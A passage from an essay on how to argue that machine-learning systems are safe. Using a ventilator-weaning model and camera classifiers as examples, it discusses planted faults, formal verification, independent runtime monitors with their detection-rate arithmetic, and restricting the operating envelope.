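Several of these objections apply to the ventilator study, including the unrealistic reference, the averaging and the reliance on single cases. These are not serious faults in a demonstration that was never meant to justify using the model, and the study points out some of them itself.

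Planted faults are probably the most neglected answer. They are the only one in the table that yields the detection rate needed for the arithmetic above. If reviewers find 27 of 30 planted faults, an assessor can begin to give a clean result some weight. However, the planted faults have to resemble real ones, and people can only plant faults they have thought of.

Gigiu warns that changing the prompt or the safety filters can alter the reasons a language model gives without visibly changing its accuracy. Each explanation must therefore be tied to a version of the model defined by its prompt and filters as well as its weights.

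### Formal verification

When an explanation can't support a claim, a mathematical proof sometimes can. Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing a partial specification, a rule that does not determine every output but has to hold for all of them. For the ventilator model, engineers might require that

$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad x_{\text{sedation}} \le -4 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) > 0.5$$

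Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible patients, and a score of −4 or lower means deep sedation. If a verifier proves this, the model will never recommend extubation for a deeply sedated patient in $\mathcal{X}$, however rare the patient's condition. Neither a clean test record nor an attribution can guarantee this.

Part of the difficulty is choosing $\mathcal{X}$. If it includes every combination of values, the DeepLIFT reference input is probably already a counterexample, since its sedation score is the lowest in the data and its output was 0.13. Engineers would have to exclude impossible patients without excluding unusual real ones. Wide ranges also make proofs much harder to compute, although Jia and colleagues cite tools that can handle some networks with millions of neurons.

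Rules for cameras are harder to write. Salay and Czarnecki suggest being less than eight feet tall as a necessary condition for being a pedestrian. A fuller description would mention legs, arms and a head, but defining a leg in pixels is no easier than defining a pedestrian. Engineers can instead prove how a classifier responds to a defined disturbance. Habli and colleagues describe tests in which the best-performing image classifier changed as simulated haze thickened. Such results are useful, but they apply only to haze as the engineers modelled it.

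### Independent monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system during use and intervenes when it detects a possible problem. It can compare outputs with fixed limits or detect inputs unlike those in the training data. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose monitor blocks sudden large commands to the propellers. The network can remain opaque because the safety argument depends mostly on a small, ordinary program that engineers can read and test.

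If a monitor catches a share $c$ of dangerous errors, the remaining rate is $p(1-c)$. With $p$ at 1 in 1,000 and $c$ at 90%, that is 1 in 10,000. But testers have to measure $c$ on dangerous errors, and the hospital in the example had none in 3,000 cases. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of dangerous errors, testers would need to see it catch 29 out of 29, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. They would probably have to create those errors artificially, and real ones may be harder to catch.

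Monitors also work best where people can define a wrong output. A monitor can check whether a propeller command is within its limit, but Habli and colleagues point out that an image classifier in use has no correct answer to compare its output with. The monitor must be independent of the model. One that blocks extubation when the sedation score is too low relies on the same score as the model, so if a nurse enters the wrong number, both will fail. The monitor also needs a safe fallback. Leaving a patient on the ventilator for another hour is usually tolerable, but a car at speed may have no comparable option.

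Salay and Czarnecki would go further and remove machine learning wherever a requirement can be fully specified. Detecting any obstacle within ten metres may be a job for conventional sensors and programmed software, even though recognising a pedestrian is not. If the car only has to avoid hitting things, detecting obstacles may be enough.

### A narrower operating envelope

The remaining option is to claim less. The makers in the two-hospital example could restrict the model to the first hospital, where the limit of 1 in 1,000 holds. Meanwhile, the second hospital could safely produce its own limit by running the model on 3,000 patients without showing anyone the advice. The trial would not show how doctors respond to the advice, so the hospital would still have to watch closely when it starts using the model.

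Narrowing the envelope gives up some of the benefit, and it works only if someone can tell when the system has left the envelope. A restriction to adults is easy to enforce, but a restriction to hospitals where staff record breathing trials in a certain way is not, because no field in the patient's record describes that practice. If the first hospital installs new software that prompts nurses to enter a result every morning, it too falls outside the envelope, though the model's inputs may look normal. The York framework therefore calls for makers to argue that a system stays safe outside its defined conditions as well as within them. For the ventilator model, that could mean withholding all advice after any change to the record-keeping software until someone has repeated the test.
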